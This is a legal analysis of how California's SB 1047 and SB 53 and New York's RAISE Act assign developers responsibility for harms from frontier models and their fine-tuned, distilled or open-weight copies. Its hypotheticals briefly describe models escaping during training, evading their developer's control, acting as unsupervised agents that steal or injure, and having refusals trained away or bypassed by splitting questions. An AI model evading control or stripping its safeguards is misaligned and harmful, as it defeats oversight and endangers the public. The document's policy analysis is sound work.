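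SB 1047 counted an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative because of a loophole in the bill's earlier text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the loophole in its June analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The earlier text exempted derivatives from most of the bill's requirements, so a developer could have trained a model, copied it to other hardware, and claimed the exemption for the copy. The committee made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives.

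The numerical line between a derivative and a new model changed several times. An early critic complained in *Thoughts on SB 1047* that the bill had no reasonable way to tell the two apart. A developer might have to answer for a copy that someone else had trained far more heavily, and a company might escape the bill by starting from an existing model. By June 5, the definition of a derivative excluded any copy whose fine-tuning had used more than 25 percent of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuners could not apply that test without knowing how much the original had used, so developers had to tell them. The committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3×10^25 operations, and the August amendments added the $10 million threshold.

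### Three fine-tunes

Suppose computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations, so 10^26 operations cost $100 million. A developer releases a covered model, and three other parties fine-tune copies of it.

A criminal who spent $1,000 on 10^21 operations to train away the model's refusals would fall far short of counting as a developer under the bill. The bill's supporters believed the original developer remained responsible for his copy. If he used it to plan a blackout, the original developer would still face the questions of whether its model materially enabled the harm and whether it took reasonable care. It could hardly claim to be surprised, because its safety protocol had to describe how it tested for the risks of post-training modifications, which include removing safeguards.

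Under SB 1047, a copy of a model fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations would have counted as a derivative. If a software company had spent $29 million on 2.9×10^25 operations to make its copy an expert in industrial control systems, the original developer would have remained responsible for the heavily modified model, and the company would have had no developer's duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much fine-tuning. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are fragments of words. OpenAI also said that its models begin to behave differently after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million tokens of original training. The committee kept the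 threshold anyway, but gave a state body the power to revise it from 2027.

If a rival laboratory had spent $31 million fine-tuning a covered model with 3.1×10^25 operations, it would have made a new covered model. It would have had to write its own protocol, run its own tests and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the new model would be the fine-tuner's responsibility and no longer the original developer's. Legislators presumably meant that, but the bill had no clause releasing the original developer. The original would still have been a covered model, and the Attorney General could have argued that it materially enabled whatever the new model did.

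So a difference of $2 million would have decided whether a company had all of a developer's duties or none. Every numerical threshold has some such effect, but a company that stopped just short of this one would also have left those duties with someone else, who had no say in what it did.

Several people might also fine-tune a model in turn. Calvin explained that after August, only someone who personally did the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning would have obligations, because people who download an open model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had. He added that common-law rules would stop people from splitting up the work to evade the bill, and that the bill's definition of a "person" included a group acting in concert. Strangers who did not coordinate would have been a harder case. If three of them, one after another, each spent $15 million on 1.5×10^25 operations, the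 final copy would have had enough fine-tuning to arguably count as a new covered model, but none of the three would have been its developer.

### The gap below $10 million

Read literally, the definition of a derivative leaves out the criminal's copy. A fine-tuned copy counts only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, and his cost $1,000. His copy isn't unmodified, and his modification is hardly "unrelated to fine-tuning". Nor is it a new covered model. The two conditions, on operations and on cost, combine in four ways:

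| Operations used in fine-tuning | Computing cost | Status of the copy on a literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3×10^25 | $10 million or less | Neither a derivative nor a covered model |
| Under 3×10^25 | Over $10 million | Derivative |
| Over 3×10^25 | $10 million or less | Neither a derivative nor a covered model |
| Over 3×10^25 | Over $10 million | New covered model |

Legislators can't have wanted this. Someone who switched off a model's safety filter at no cost would have made a derivative, while someone who paid $1,000 to train the refusals out would not. The category of fine-tuned derivatives would also have become empty once 3×10^25 operations cost less than $10 million, because no copy could then have met both conditions. Zvi expected prices to fall that far by January 2027.

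The most likely explanation is a drafting error in August. The committee's June text put no cost condition on derivatives, and neither did the July version as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described it. The August amendment was meant to keep small fine-tuners from becoming developers, and adding "more than $10 million" to the definition of a covered model achieves that. The definition of a derivative needed the opposite condition, so that a fine-tuned copy remained a derivative if it had used no more than 3×10^25 operations *or* had cost no more than $10 million. The drafters seem to have put "more than $10 million" in both definitions.

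A court could have worked around the slip. A model can't run without other software, so the criminal's copy might have qualified as a copy "combined with other software", although that reading would make the separate category for fine-tuned copies almost pointless. Or the Attorney General could have argued that the *original* model materially enabled the harm, whatever the copy's status, since nearly all of the copy's ability came from the original training. The duty to test for post-training modifications had no cost condition either. The gap would therefore have weakened the duties that expressly mentioned derivatives, such as the duty to put safeguards in place, without freeing the original developer altogether.

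Commentators seem to have missed the mistake. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and Zvi told readers that the original developer remained responsible for any fine-tune costing less than $10 million. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech included the cost condition but gave 3×10^25 operations as a minimum instead of a maximum, which would have made every fine-tuned derivative a covered model as well. The policy-tracking firm MultiState came closest to describing the literal effect, writing in *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* that the amendment "exempts fine-tuned covered models that cost less than $10 million", but it presented this as a gesture to open-source advocates, not as a mistake.

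### The objection from open-weight developers

Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and change the models. Meta does this with its Llama models, and told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that Llama 3 had been downloaded 20 million times between April and August 2024. A company that publishes its weights cannot watch for misuse or cut off a user, as it could if it kept them private. The bill's opponents argued that such a company would be held responsible for whatever strangers did with their copies.

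The California Chamber of Commerce also objected to the "full shutdown" requirement, under which a developer had to be able to stop its models from operating, because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The blog From the New World attacked the words "combined with other software". If someone used a model to write emails and added a link to malware, the model would have done only its ordinary job, but the combination would be a derivative, so the model's developer might be liable for the crime.

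That example was stronger against the early text than against the final text, which had a combination exclusion and a narrower cyberattack category. A model that wrote the deceptive emails at the center of a huge attack might still have counted as conducting part of it.

Wiener's main concession was on shutdown. The newsletter Transformer reported in *Wiener* that, before the June amendments, he promised to clarify that the requirement applied only to models in the developer's possession and that developers would not be liable if someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model. The committee's June text limited the shutdown of derivatives to those the developer controlled, and the final text did the same for covered models.

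Wiener and the sponsors also presented the $10 million floor as protection for open source, and Calvin stressed that it was permanent and no agency could change it. But the floor protected people who fine-tune open models, not the companies that release them. It could have left those companies worse off, because they kept any responsibility that did not pass to a fine-tuner. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the floor makes no difference, because reaching the threshold of 3×10^25 operations already costs $30 million. If the price fell to 20 cents, a fine-tuner could use up to 5×10^25 operations before becoming a developer, and on the supporters' understanding the original developer would be responsible for the resulting model.

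SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* reported that, even after the amendments, some critics expected the bill to stifle open-source projects. In early September, a critic quoted in MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) thought that it could slow or stop the release of open models, or even their training. Wiener replied that developers were not responsible if someone tweaked an open model and turned it into, effectively, a different one. He overstated the bill's protection for developers, because its test was how much computing the fine-tuner used and paid for, not how far the model's behavior changed. A criminal can spend $1,000 to make a model that refuses harmful requests comply with them, without becoming responsible for it as a developer.

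A better defense is that the bill treated copies outside the developer's control differently before and after release. After release, the duties to shut down derivatives and report incidents affecting them applied only to those the developer controlled, so it did not have to police 20 million downloads. Before release, the duty to put safeguards in place and the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model covered every derivative, controlled or not, so the developer had to consider what people were likely to do with the copies they downloaded.

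The objectors were right that this would still have been a heavy burden on open-weight developers. If anyone can train a safeguard away for $1,000, it does little to make publishing the weights safe, and a careful developer would have had to judge the model almost as if the safeguard did not exist. A model that was dangerous without its safeguards might have been lawful to offer through a website but unlawful to publish as weights. Supporters could answer that the difference is justified because nobody can recall published weights. Zvi thought the bill was lenient in excusing open-weight developers from shutting down copies they did not control, since the world might one day need to shut them down. In 2024 all of this concerned future models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that developers had trained the most advanced models of the day with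 roughly a tenth of the computing power at which the bill would apply.

### The duty to make harm traceable

Section 22603(b)(4) would have required a developer, before releasing a covered model, to take reasonable care to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible", that the actions of the model and its derivatives, and any critical harms resulting from those actions, could be "accurately and reliably attributed to them".

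The spring version went further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) summarized it as requiring developers to make actions and harms traceable to the model "and any user responsible". The Assembly committee deleted the reference to the user in June without explaining why. The change suited open-weight developers, who usually can't know who is running their models. The words "reasonable care" were added in August. Zvi concluded that the duty did not require perfect attribution, and contrasted it with AB 3211, which by his account called for watermarks (hidden marks in a model's output) that were 99 percent reliable.

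The bill did not list methods, and what counted as reasonable would have depended on how the developer supplied the model. A company running the model on its own servers could have kept records of requests, answers and commands sent to other programs, and of the model version that produced them. It could also have given the model a digital credential to present whenever it acted on someone else's system, so that a power grid operator, for example, could tell which model had logged in. A developer that published its weights would have had no such records. It could have tried to train a recognizable mark into the model's output, but a fine-tuner might remove it. The duty would therefore have required less of developers that published weights, even though harm from their models would have been harder to trace.

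Tracing an action to a model does not show that the model materially enabled a harm. In the blackout example, good records could prove that the attack plan came from this model on a particular day, but not whether the group would have succeeded without it. Without records, however, an investigator might never learn that a model was involved, and the legal question would not arise.

No enacted state law appears to have kept the duty to make a model's actions traceable. SB 53's main duties are to plan, disclose and report, so a developer deciding whether it must report a disaster has only the records it happened to keep.

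### The veto

Newsom's veto message objected to how the bill selected models and did not mention derivatives, open weights or the words "materially enabled". Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was working in a high-risk setting, making critical decisions or using sensitive data, and for applying stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

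His point about small models reveals a limit in the bill's rules on causation, which required a critical harm to involve a covered model or a derivative. If someone trained a small model from scratch to design toxins, and it helped to kill thousands of people, the bill would not have applied to its developer. It also would not have applied to the developer of a small model trained on a large model's output, because such a model is not a copy of the large one, although New York's RAISE Act later covered some models of this kind. The large model's developer might have been held responsible, but only if the large model had materially enabled the deaths. Regulators could not have closed this gap, because they could have changed the computing thresholds from 2027 but not the rule that training had to cost more than $100 million.

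Still, size can be a sensible way to choose which models to examine. Assessing a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors", as Newsom suggested, would require someone to assess every system, including thousands of small ones, to find out which are dangerous. A size threshold limits that work to a few companies that can afford it, though it misses some dangerous models. Newsom did not propose an alternative test in his veto message.

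The complaint about "basic functions" is less persuasive. The bill's safety duties applied to the model as a whole and concerned only critical harms, so a company would not have faced a new test each time a customer asked for a recipe. The setting in which a model is used also reveals little about deliberate misuse, since someone who wants help with a weapon can ask for it in an ordinary chat window.

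The setting matters much more when a company combines a model with something dangerous. In the earlier chemical plant example, the company that connected the model to the valves chose the hazardous setting, but the bill gave a developer's duties only to the company that had trained the model. Newsom did not make this argument, but it follows from his. A law written around one large model assigns responsibility first to whoever trained it, even when someone else's decision made the model dangerous.

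Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if it rested on evidence. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 but no condition on cost.

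## New York's 2025 RAISE Act and its test for an intervening human actor

On June 12, 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, borrowed a good deal from the California bill, including the phrase "caused or materially enabled". According to Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, the New York bill was drafted more narrowly to avoid the opposition that SB 1047 had met. It also contained a rule, absent from SB 1047, for when harm inflicted by another person is still attributed to the developer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) explains that New York governors often sign a bill in return for the legislature's promise to amend it. Lawmakers later repealed and replaced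 the text Hochul signed.

### Two routes to a critical harm

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Hochul signed it, imposed duties only on a "large developer", meaning a person or company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Each frontier model had to have taken more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, a cost condition that SB 53 lacks.

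A critical harm was the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to money or property, that a large developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model caused or materially enabled. It also had to come about in one of two ways:

1. Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. An AI model acts with "no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. Soliciting such a crime, or aiding and abetting it, also counts.

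New York's definition lacks SB 1047's separate categories for cyberattacks and for other comparably grave harms. In the earlier blackout example, criminals got an attack plan from a model and then attacked the power company themselves. New York's definition would not have covered that blackout even if it had done $2 billion of damage. The Attorney General might have argued that the model aided and abetted the attack, and that no human intervened when it answered. But the criminals asked for the plan and directed the work, which looks like meaningful human intervention. *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the definition as covering a model that could help a person commit a foreseeable crime, which is broader than the wording supports.

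In other respects the New York definition was wider than SB 1047's. It had no exclusion for public information and no combination exclusion, so a developer whose model had only repeated information from a library book would have had to argue that the model did not "materially" enable the harm. The deaths or losses also did not have to come from a single event. If a thousand copies of an autonomous agent each stole $1 million, the state could have argued that the thefts added up to a critical harm.

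Bores had introduced a broader bill on March 5, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and legislators narrowed it at almost every point that matters for attribution:

| | March 2025 | As passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's activities that count | Creation, use, storage, release | Use, storage, release |
| Autonomous conduct | "Limited" human intervention | "No meaningful" human intervention |
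| Harm that another person inflicts | Counts if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely" | Counts only on three conditions |
| Distilled models | All covered | Covered if computing cost over $5 million |
| Contract terms shifting liability to users | Void | No rule |
| Maximum penalty | 5 percent of computing cost for frontier models, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million |

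Dropping "creation" may have mattered less than it seems. If a model escaped from its developer's servers during training, the state could have argued that training is a "use" of the model. The act's definition of deployment supports that argument, because it covers using a model but makes an exception for training, which would be unnecessary if training were not a use.

### The ban on deployment

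The act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included the developer's own use of the model and making it foreseeably available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place against such a risk. The Attorney General could seek penalties and an injunction even if nobody had been hurt.

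The ban did not depend on evaluations, so a developer that never looked for the risk could still have violated it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* incorrectly described the ban as requiring developers to hold a model back if their evaluations showed an unreasonable risk. A chart by Gluck, a Future of Privacy Forum analyst, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* labels the ban "strict liability". The label is partly right, because the ban depended on the risk that deployment created and did not mention what the developer knew. But strict liability applies regardless of how careful someone was, whereas "unreasonable" comes from negligence law and allows a developer to weigh a risk against its benefits and precautions.

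The ban applied only to the risk of a *critical harm*, so it depended on the full definition of that term, including the sentence about intervening human actors.

### The three conditions applied

The intervening human actor clause was the last sentence of the definition. Harm that an intervening person inflicted did not count as a result of the developer's activities unless all of the following were true:

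1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
3. Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

Read strictly, "it" in the preventability condition is the person's conduct, though "mitigated" makes better sense of the harm.

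Suppose that a terrorist gets stuck while making a nerve agent, a chatbot explains his mistake, and 150 people die. The developer's release of the model was a substantial factor if he would otherwise have failed, and arguably also if it saved him a year. Developers test their models for this kind of misuse, so they could hardly call it unforeseeable, although they could argue that it was not "probable". The harm was preventable if the model lacked a filter that other companies use. If the developer had every reasonable filter and the terrorist got past them by splitting his question into innocent-looking pieces, the harm was not preventable, so the 150 deaths are not a critical harm.

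Given that result, a careful developer could have concluded that no critical harm had occurred. Large developers had 72 hours to report a "safety incident", which included any known critical harm. The developer would probably have had to report anyway, because unauthorized use of a model was also a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm. An attack that exposes a hole in the filters is such evidence, because the next attack by the same method would be foreseeable and preventable.

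Suppose a thief copies the model's weights from a poorly protected server and sells them to a militia, which uses them to make the nerve agent. The developer's relevant activity is its storage of the model. The developer could not easily call the theft unforeseeable, since the act required its safety protocol to describe protections against unauthorized access "including by sophisticated actors", and the clause lists security measures as a means of prevention. But because the militia inflicted the harm, not the thief, the Attorney General would have to show that the militia's attack was a probable consequence of bad storage, which is harder than showing the same about the theft. Proving the theft alone would be enough for a report, provided it had demonstrably increased the risk.

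Finally, suppose the developer publishes the weights, and a customer spends $1,000 training away the model's refusals before using it to make the nerve agent. Nearly all of the model's ability came from the developer, and someone is almost certain to remove the safeguards once the weights are public. The dispute would be about whether the attack was reasonably preventable. The developer could argue that it wasn't, because no safeguard survives in a model that anyone can retrain.

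If that argument succeeded, it would undermine the ban, because the harder a model was to make safe, the less the harm from it would count as critical and the weaker the case against releasing it would be. A court could have avoided this result by treating the choice not to publish the weights as one of the available measures. A developer that keeps a dangerous model on its own servers, where it can refuse requests and close accounts, has adopted a security measure in the ordinary sense of the term. A court reading the clause alongside the ban would very likely have accepted this, since the ban assumes that a developer can decline to deploy. It would still have had to decide whether it was reasonable to expect developers to keep weights private, and open-weight developers would have strongly contested that.

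### Stricter than tort law for the state, looser for developers

In California tort law, a defendant who blames a third party for an injury must prove all four elements of a superseding cause to avoid responsibility. Under the New York clause, by contrast, harm by another person counted only if all three conditions were met, so it was excluded if any one failed. The Attorney General would presumably have had to prove all three, because they were part of the definition of critical harm.

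The clause also favored the developer more in how it treated the other person's conduct. In California, that conduct is a superseding cause only if it is highly unusual or extraordinary, and in *Derdiarian* the New York Court of Appeals kept a contractor responsible for a driver's act because it was a foreseeable consequence of the contractor's negligence. The clause required the conduct to be foreseeable as a *probable* consequence. A court could hold a careless defendant responsible for a crime that was neither extraordinary nor probable, but on the face of the clause the developer could ignore such a crime.

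How many crimes fall into this gap depends on what "probable" means. Suppose a developer estimates that releasing a model would create a 2 percent chance each year that somebody uses it to kill more than 100 people. The chance of at least one such attack within five years is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 percent, which few people would call a reasonable risk. But if "probable" means more likely than not, an attack would not become a probable consequence until the 35th year, and the developer could release the model now without breaking the ban.

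Judges would have had good reason to reject that reading. A ban on unreasonable *risk* would be nearly pointless if it covered only disasters that were more likely than not to happen. Older tort decisions also use "natural and probable consequence" to mean little more than a foreseeable one. The clause required the person's *conduct* to be foreseeable and did not mention the size of the harm. When millions of people use a model, some will almost certainly try to misuse it. As in *Derdiarian* and *Galman*, much would depend on whether the judge described the event as "a user sought help with a weapon" or as "a user killed 150 people with a nerve agent". Still, legislators replaced "more likely" in the March text with "probable" in the June text, and a developer's lawyer would argue that they meant to narrow the definition.

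The substantial-factor condition is close to the test that New York courts already use. It shifted the March version's focus from whether a model made harm more likely to whether it helped cause a particular harm. In the blackout example, a model raised the attackers' chance of success from 40 to 60 percent. The March wording would probably have covered deaths from a weapon that a model had made more likely by that much. Under the June wording, the developer could reply that its model had probably made no difference to this particular attack. A developer can estimate before release how much a model raises the odds of success, but cannot test what caused an attack that has not happened yet.

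In tort law, preventability bears on whether the defendant was careless, or whether a product's design was defective because a safer one was feasible, rather than on causation. An injured person must prove carelessness to win a negligence suit, so the clause demanded nothing unusual compared with a whole lawsuit. But because the clause was part of a definition, whether an event counted as a critical harm depended partly on whether the developer was to blame. The words "or mitigated" lowered the bar somewhat, since a precaution that would have cut the deaths from 300 to 150 was enough.

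### A definition that lawyers read as a defense

Most commentators treated the clause as a limit on liability. Baker McKenzie discussed it under the heading "Legal defense" and said that a defendant would not be liable unless its activities were a substantial factor in "enabling or increasing the likelihood" of the harm. That phrase resembles the March wording more than the June wording. Gluck called the clause a liability limitation. She also stated the preventability condition backwards, as a requirement that the harm could *not* have been reasonably prevented, and quoted superseded wording for other parts of the definition. A law-firm summary, the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), detailed the definition of critical harm but omitted the clause.

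The clause was part of the definition of critical harm, and the act did not make anyone liable just because such a harm occurred. It penalized developers for failing in their duties, ruled out private lawsuits for violations, and left other rights and remedies unchanged. If a developer's model had helped the terrorist, meeting all three conditions would not have been enough to make the developer liable under the act. If one condition had failed, the victims' families could still have sued the developer for negligence under ordinary tort law.

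Section 1422(3) came closer to being a defense. It preserved a large developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" might be responsible for harm resulting from a critical harm or a violation, but it did not guarantee that the assertion would succeed. Its opening words, "Nothing in this subdivision", seem to be a drafting error, because the subdivision consists of that one sentence. The drafters presumably meant the whole section on violations. Developers would most likely have used the provision to argue about penalties, which the court had to set according to the severity of the violation.

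Opponents took little notice of either provision. Five days after the bill passed, the technology trade group CCIA (2025) said that the bill would hold developers responsible for uses they did not control and would eliminate legal protections they relied on. The March bill had included a rule against shifting liability by contract, but the version that passed did not. Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix* claimed that when someone misused a model, the original developer would have to prove that it was not responsible, as if Ford had to answer for a criminal who drove one of its trucks to the scene of a crime. Both the March and June versions presumed the opposite, that harm by another person did not count unless the state could show more. Ford would also clearly not be responsible under the test, since no reasonable change to the truck's design would have stopped the crime.

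Industry groups had a better argument about uncertainty. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) objected that the bill then before the legislature would require developers to predict every hypothetical downstream use. The clause as passed covered only probable conduct, so developers did not have to go that far. But they still had to guess what "probable" meant, and the act gave no examples.

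Martin Ebers, a law professor, raised a different objection in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*. The act placed all of its duties on developers and none on the people who fine-tune a model, build it into a product or use it, even though these people may be better able to see a particular danger. The clause did not resolve this objection, because it could excuse a developer from considering some of the harm that others did without requiring those others to consider it.

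### When the intervening actor is not human

The clause applied to a harm "inflicted by an intervening *human* actor" and did not mention harm inflicted by another company's AI agent. For example, a frontier model might give a working toxin recipe to another company's unsupervised agent, which then orders the ingredients and has a laboratory release the toxin. On a literal reading, none of the three conditions would have applied, and the state would have had to show only that the developer's release of its model caused or materially enabled the resulting deaths.

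The developer would then have been worse off than if it had given the same recipe to a terrorist. Legislators are unlikely to have intended that. They may not have considered a machine in that position, since the older law on superseding causes is about people and natural events. The developer could have argued that a human behind the agent, such as the person who set it running, inflicted the harm. That argument might work if the person wanted the deaths, but it would be strained if he had only told the agent to run some experiments. Failing that, the developer could have relied on its right to blame another "entity, or factor", though that right did not address what counts as a critical harm.

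The part of the definition on autonomous conduct was broader and, as in SB 1047, covered conduct by any "artificial intelligence model", not only the developer's own. The act therefore recognized that another company's AI could do the harm, but did not treat that AI as an intervening cause that might relieve the developer of responsibility.

The act is also hard to apply when a person starts an agent and leaves it alone. If a criminal tells an agent to empty a bank's accounts and does nothing more, his instruction might count as meaningful human intervention, and the theft would fall outside the definition. If it does not count, the theft is autonomous conduct, but the developer could still argue that the criminal inflicted the loss and invoke the three conditions. The act did not define "meaningful", and whether the instruction counted would probably have depended on how much the agent decided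 for itself.

Treating a machine's conduct as if a person had done it also has supporters in tort law. In a law journal, Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong, courts should let an injured person's case reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. New York's definition used a similar comparison only to identify which conduct developers had to guard against.

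### Distilled models, transfers and combinations

Under SB 1047, responsibility for a modified copy passed to someone who had fine-tuned it heavily enough. The RAISE Act had no such rule. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* listed "No Post-Training Liability" among the bill's differences from SB 1047, and according to a National Law Review article, companies would not be liable for simply adding a layer on top of a frontier model. A company that modified someone else's model took on duties only if it was a large developer, one that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models.

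The act also covered some smaller models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one or on its output. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if the larger model met the tests of computing power and cost and the distillation itself used more than $5 million of computing. This closed part of the gap that Newsom had pointed out in his veto message. But the smaller model had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, so a model that had learned only to design toxins might not have been covered. The act also excluded models distilled from other distilled models, because the original had to be a full-size frontier model.

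The rule defined which models counted as frontier models but did not assign duties for them. Suppose a startup spends $6 million training a small model on the answers of a rival's chatbot. The result is a frontier model, but the startup is not a large developer because it has spent far less than $100 million, so nobody has to write a safety protocol for the new model. If a terrorist uses the new model to cause harm, the rival might still be responsible for having released the larger model, but the Attorney General would have to trace the harm back through the startup's training and then satisfy all three conditions.

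If a person transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer and took on the act's duties from then on. Baker McKenzie discussed this rule as a qualification to the act's exemption for universities doing academic research. The rule would have applied to a company that bought a university's model, but it also covered any other seller. Because the transfer had to be complete, a developer remained the large developer if it licensed its model, published the weights but kept the copyright, or sold everything except the right to go on using a copy. A customer who stripped out a model's safeguards would therefore not have become its developer, however dangerous the result, but a buyer who acquired full rights would have, even without changing the model.

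The RAISE Act required a developer's protocol to describe in detail how it would test whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that would "increase the risk of critical harm". For combinations, this meant comparing the model alone with the model connected to, for example, a web browser or a program that controls laboratory equipment. SB 1047's combination exclusion had let a developer disregard harm from a combined system to which its model contributed little, whereas the New York text made the developer examine such systems before release. Gluck observed that the act did not explicitly mandate any specific test. But the developer had to implement its protocol as well as write it, so describing tests without running them would hardly have been enough.

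## California's SB 53 in 2025: "materially contribute"

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener amended his pending bill, SB 53, to follow its recommendations. SB 1047 had defined a harm and then regulated the risk of it, whereas SB 53 defines the risk itself, so a developer has to consider probability and causation together.

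### The definition of catastrophic risk

In the act that Newsom signed, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the definition of catastrophic risk starts from a "foreseeable and material risk". The risk must be that something a frontier developer does with a frontier model, whether "development, storage, use, or deployment", "will materially contribute" to a great harm. More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or the property damaged or lost must be worth over $1 billion. The harm must also arise from a single incident that involves a frontier model doing one of three things:

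1. Providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Engaging, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. Evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires that the developer be able to foresee the risk, but not any particular person's conduct, because the act has no intervening human actor clause. Under New York's 2025 text, a developer could argue that an attack with a 2 percent yearly chance was not a "probable consequence" of releasing its model. Under SB 53, it would have to argue that a 2 percent yearly chance of more than 50 deaths is not a material risk, which few people would accept. The act does not define "material" here. The sensible reading is that materiality depends on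 both the probability and the size of the harm, so a developer could ignore a one-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths but not a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths. The word "will" does not require certainty, because it is part of the description of what might happen.

The phrase "materially contribute" applies to the developer's activity at every stage of a model's life. A model that escapes during training falls under "development", one that a thief copies falls under "storage", and one that the company runs for its own engineers falls under "use". "Deployment" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer that gives outside testers access to a model has therefore not deployed it, but its development of the model may still have contributed to any harm the model does while they are testing it.

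Deaths and serious injuries both count toward the threshold of more than 50 people. The act does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage, so if an agent stole $300 million from a bank and the bank's market value then fell by $2 billion, only the $300 million would count, which is far below the property damage threshold. The developer's activity has to contribute to the harm to more than 50 people, which matters when a model makes an attack larger. Suppose a cult has enough nerve agent to kill 30 people at one subway station. A model helps the cult make more, and the cult kills 30 people at each of two stations. If the model's help improved the whole batch, its release contributed to 60 deaths. If the help only produced the supply used at the second station, the release contributed to 30 deaths, and the event does not meet the threshold.

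The words "single incident" also narrow the definition. If a thousand copies of an autonomous agent each stole $1.1 million, the total would be $1.1 billion. The 2025 New York text arguably let the state add such thefts together. Under SB 53, the state could call the thefts one incident if one criminal launched every copy on the same night, but could hardly do so if the copies worked for different owners over a year. Slow harms would also be hard to treat as a single incident, for example if an agent quietly corrupted drug doses at thirty hospitals and seriously injured two patients at each.

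Of the three kinds of conduct, only assistance with weapons covers a model's help to a person who does the harm himself. If criminals use a model's plan to black out a city themselves, the blackout is not the kind of incident SB 53 covers, however much the model helped. Because a cyberattack must occur without meaningful supervision to count, a criminal who watches his hacking agent and approves each step takes the attack outside the definition, while one who leaves the agent unattended keeps it inside. A court might avoid this odd result by holding that "oversight" and "supervision" mean control by someone trying to prevent harm, but nothing in the definition requires that reading.

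SB 53's list of crimes leaves out accidents. Suppose an unsupervised agent in a chemical plant opened the wrong valve and killed 80 people. A human who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, which is not on the list, but would be very unlikely to be guilty of murder. SB 1047 and the 2025 New York text both covered recklessness and gross negligence. Under SB 53, the accident counts only if the agent had evaded the control of its developer or user, though the evasion does not have to be a crime.

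### How the definition changed between July and September

The first detailed committee account of the new definition is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16. The committee was considering the text of July 8, which differed from the final act in most respects that matter for attribution:

| | July 8 text | Enacted text |
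|---|---|---|
| Models | Any foundation model of a large developer | Frontier models only |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Event | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting in one | Conducting one without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Autonomous crimes | "Limited" human intervention; extortion, theft, any serious or violent felony | "No meaningful" human oversight, intervention or supervision; murder, assault, extortion, theft |
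| Causal verb | "Materially contribute" | "Materially contribute" |
| Exclusions | None | Three |
| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $1 million per violation |

The committee's own amendments lowered the number of people from 100 to 50, without explanation, and set a maximum penalty of $10 million. Legislators made most of the other changes by September 5, and nearly all of them favored developers. In a second analysis, for a hearing on September 11, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

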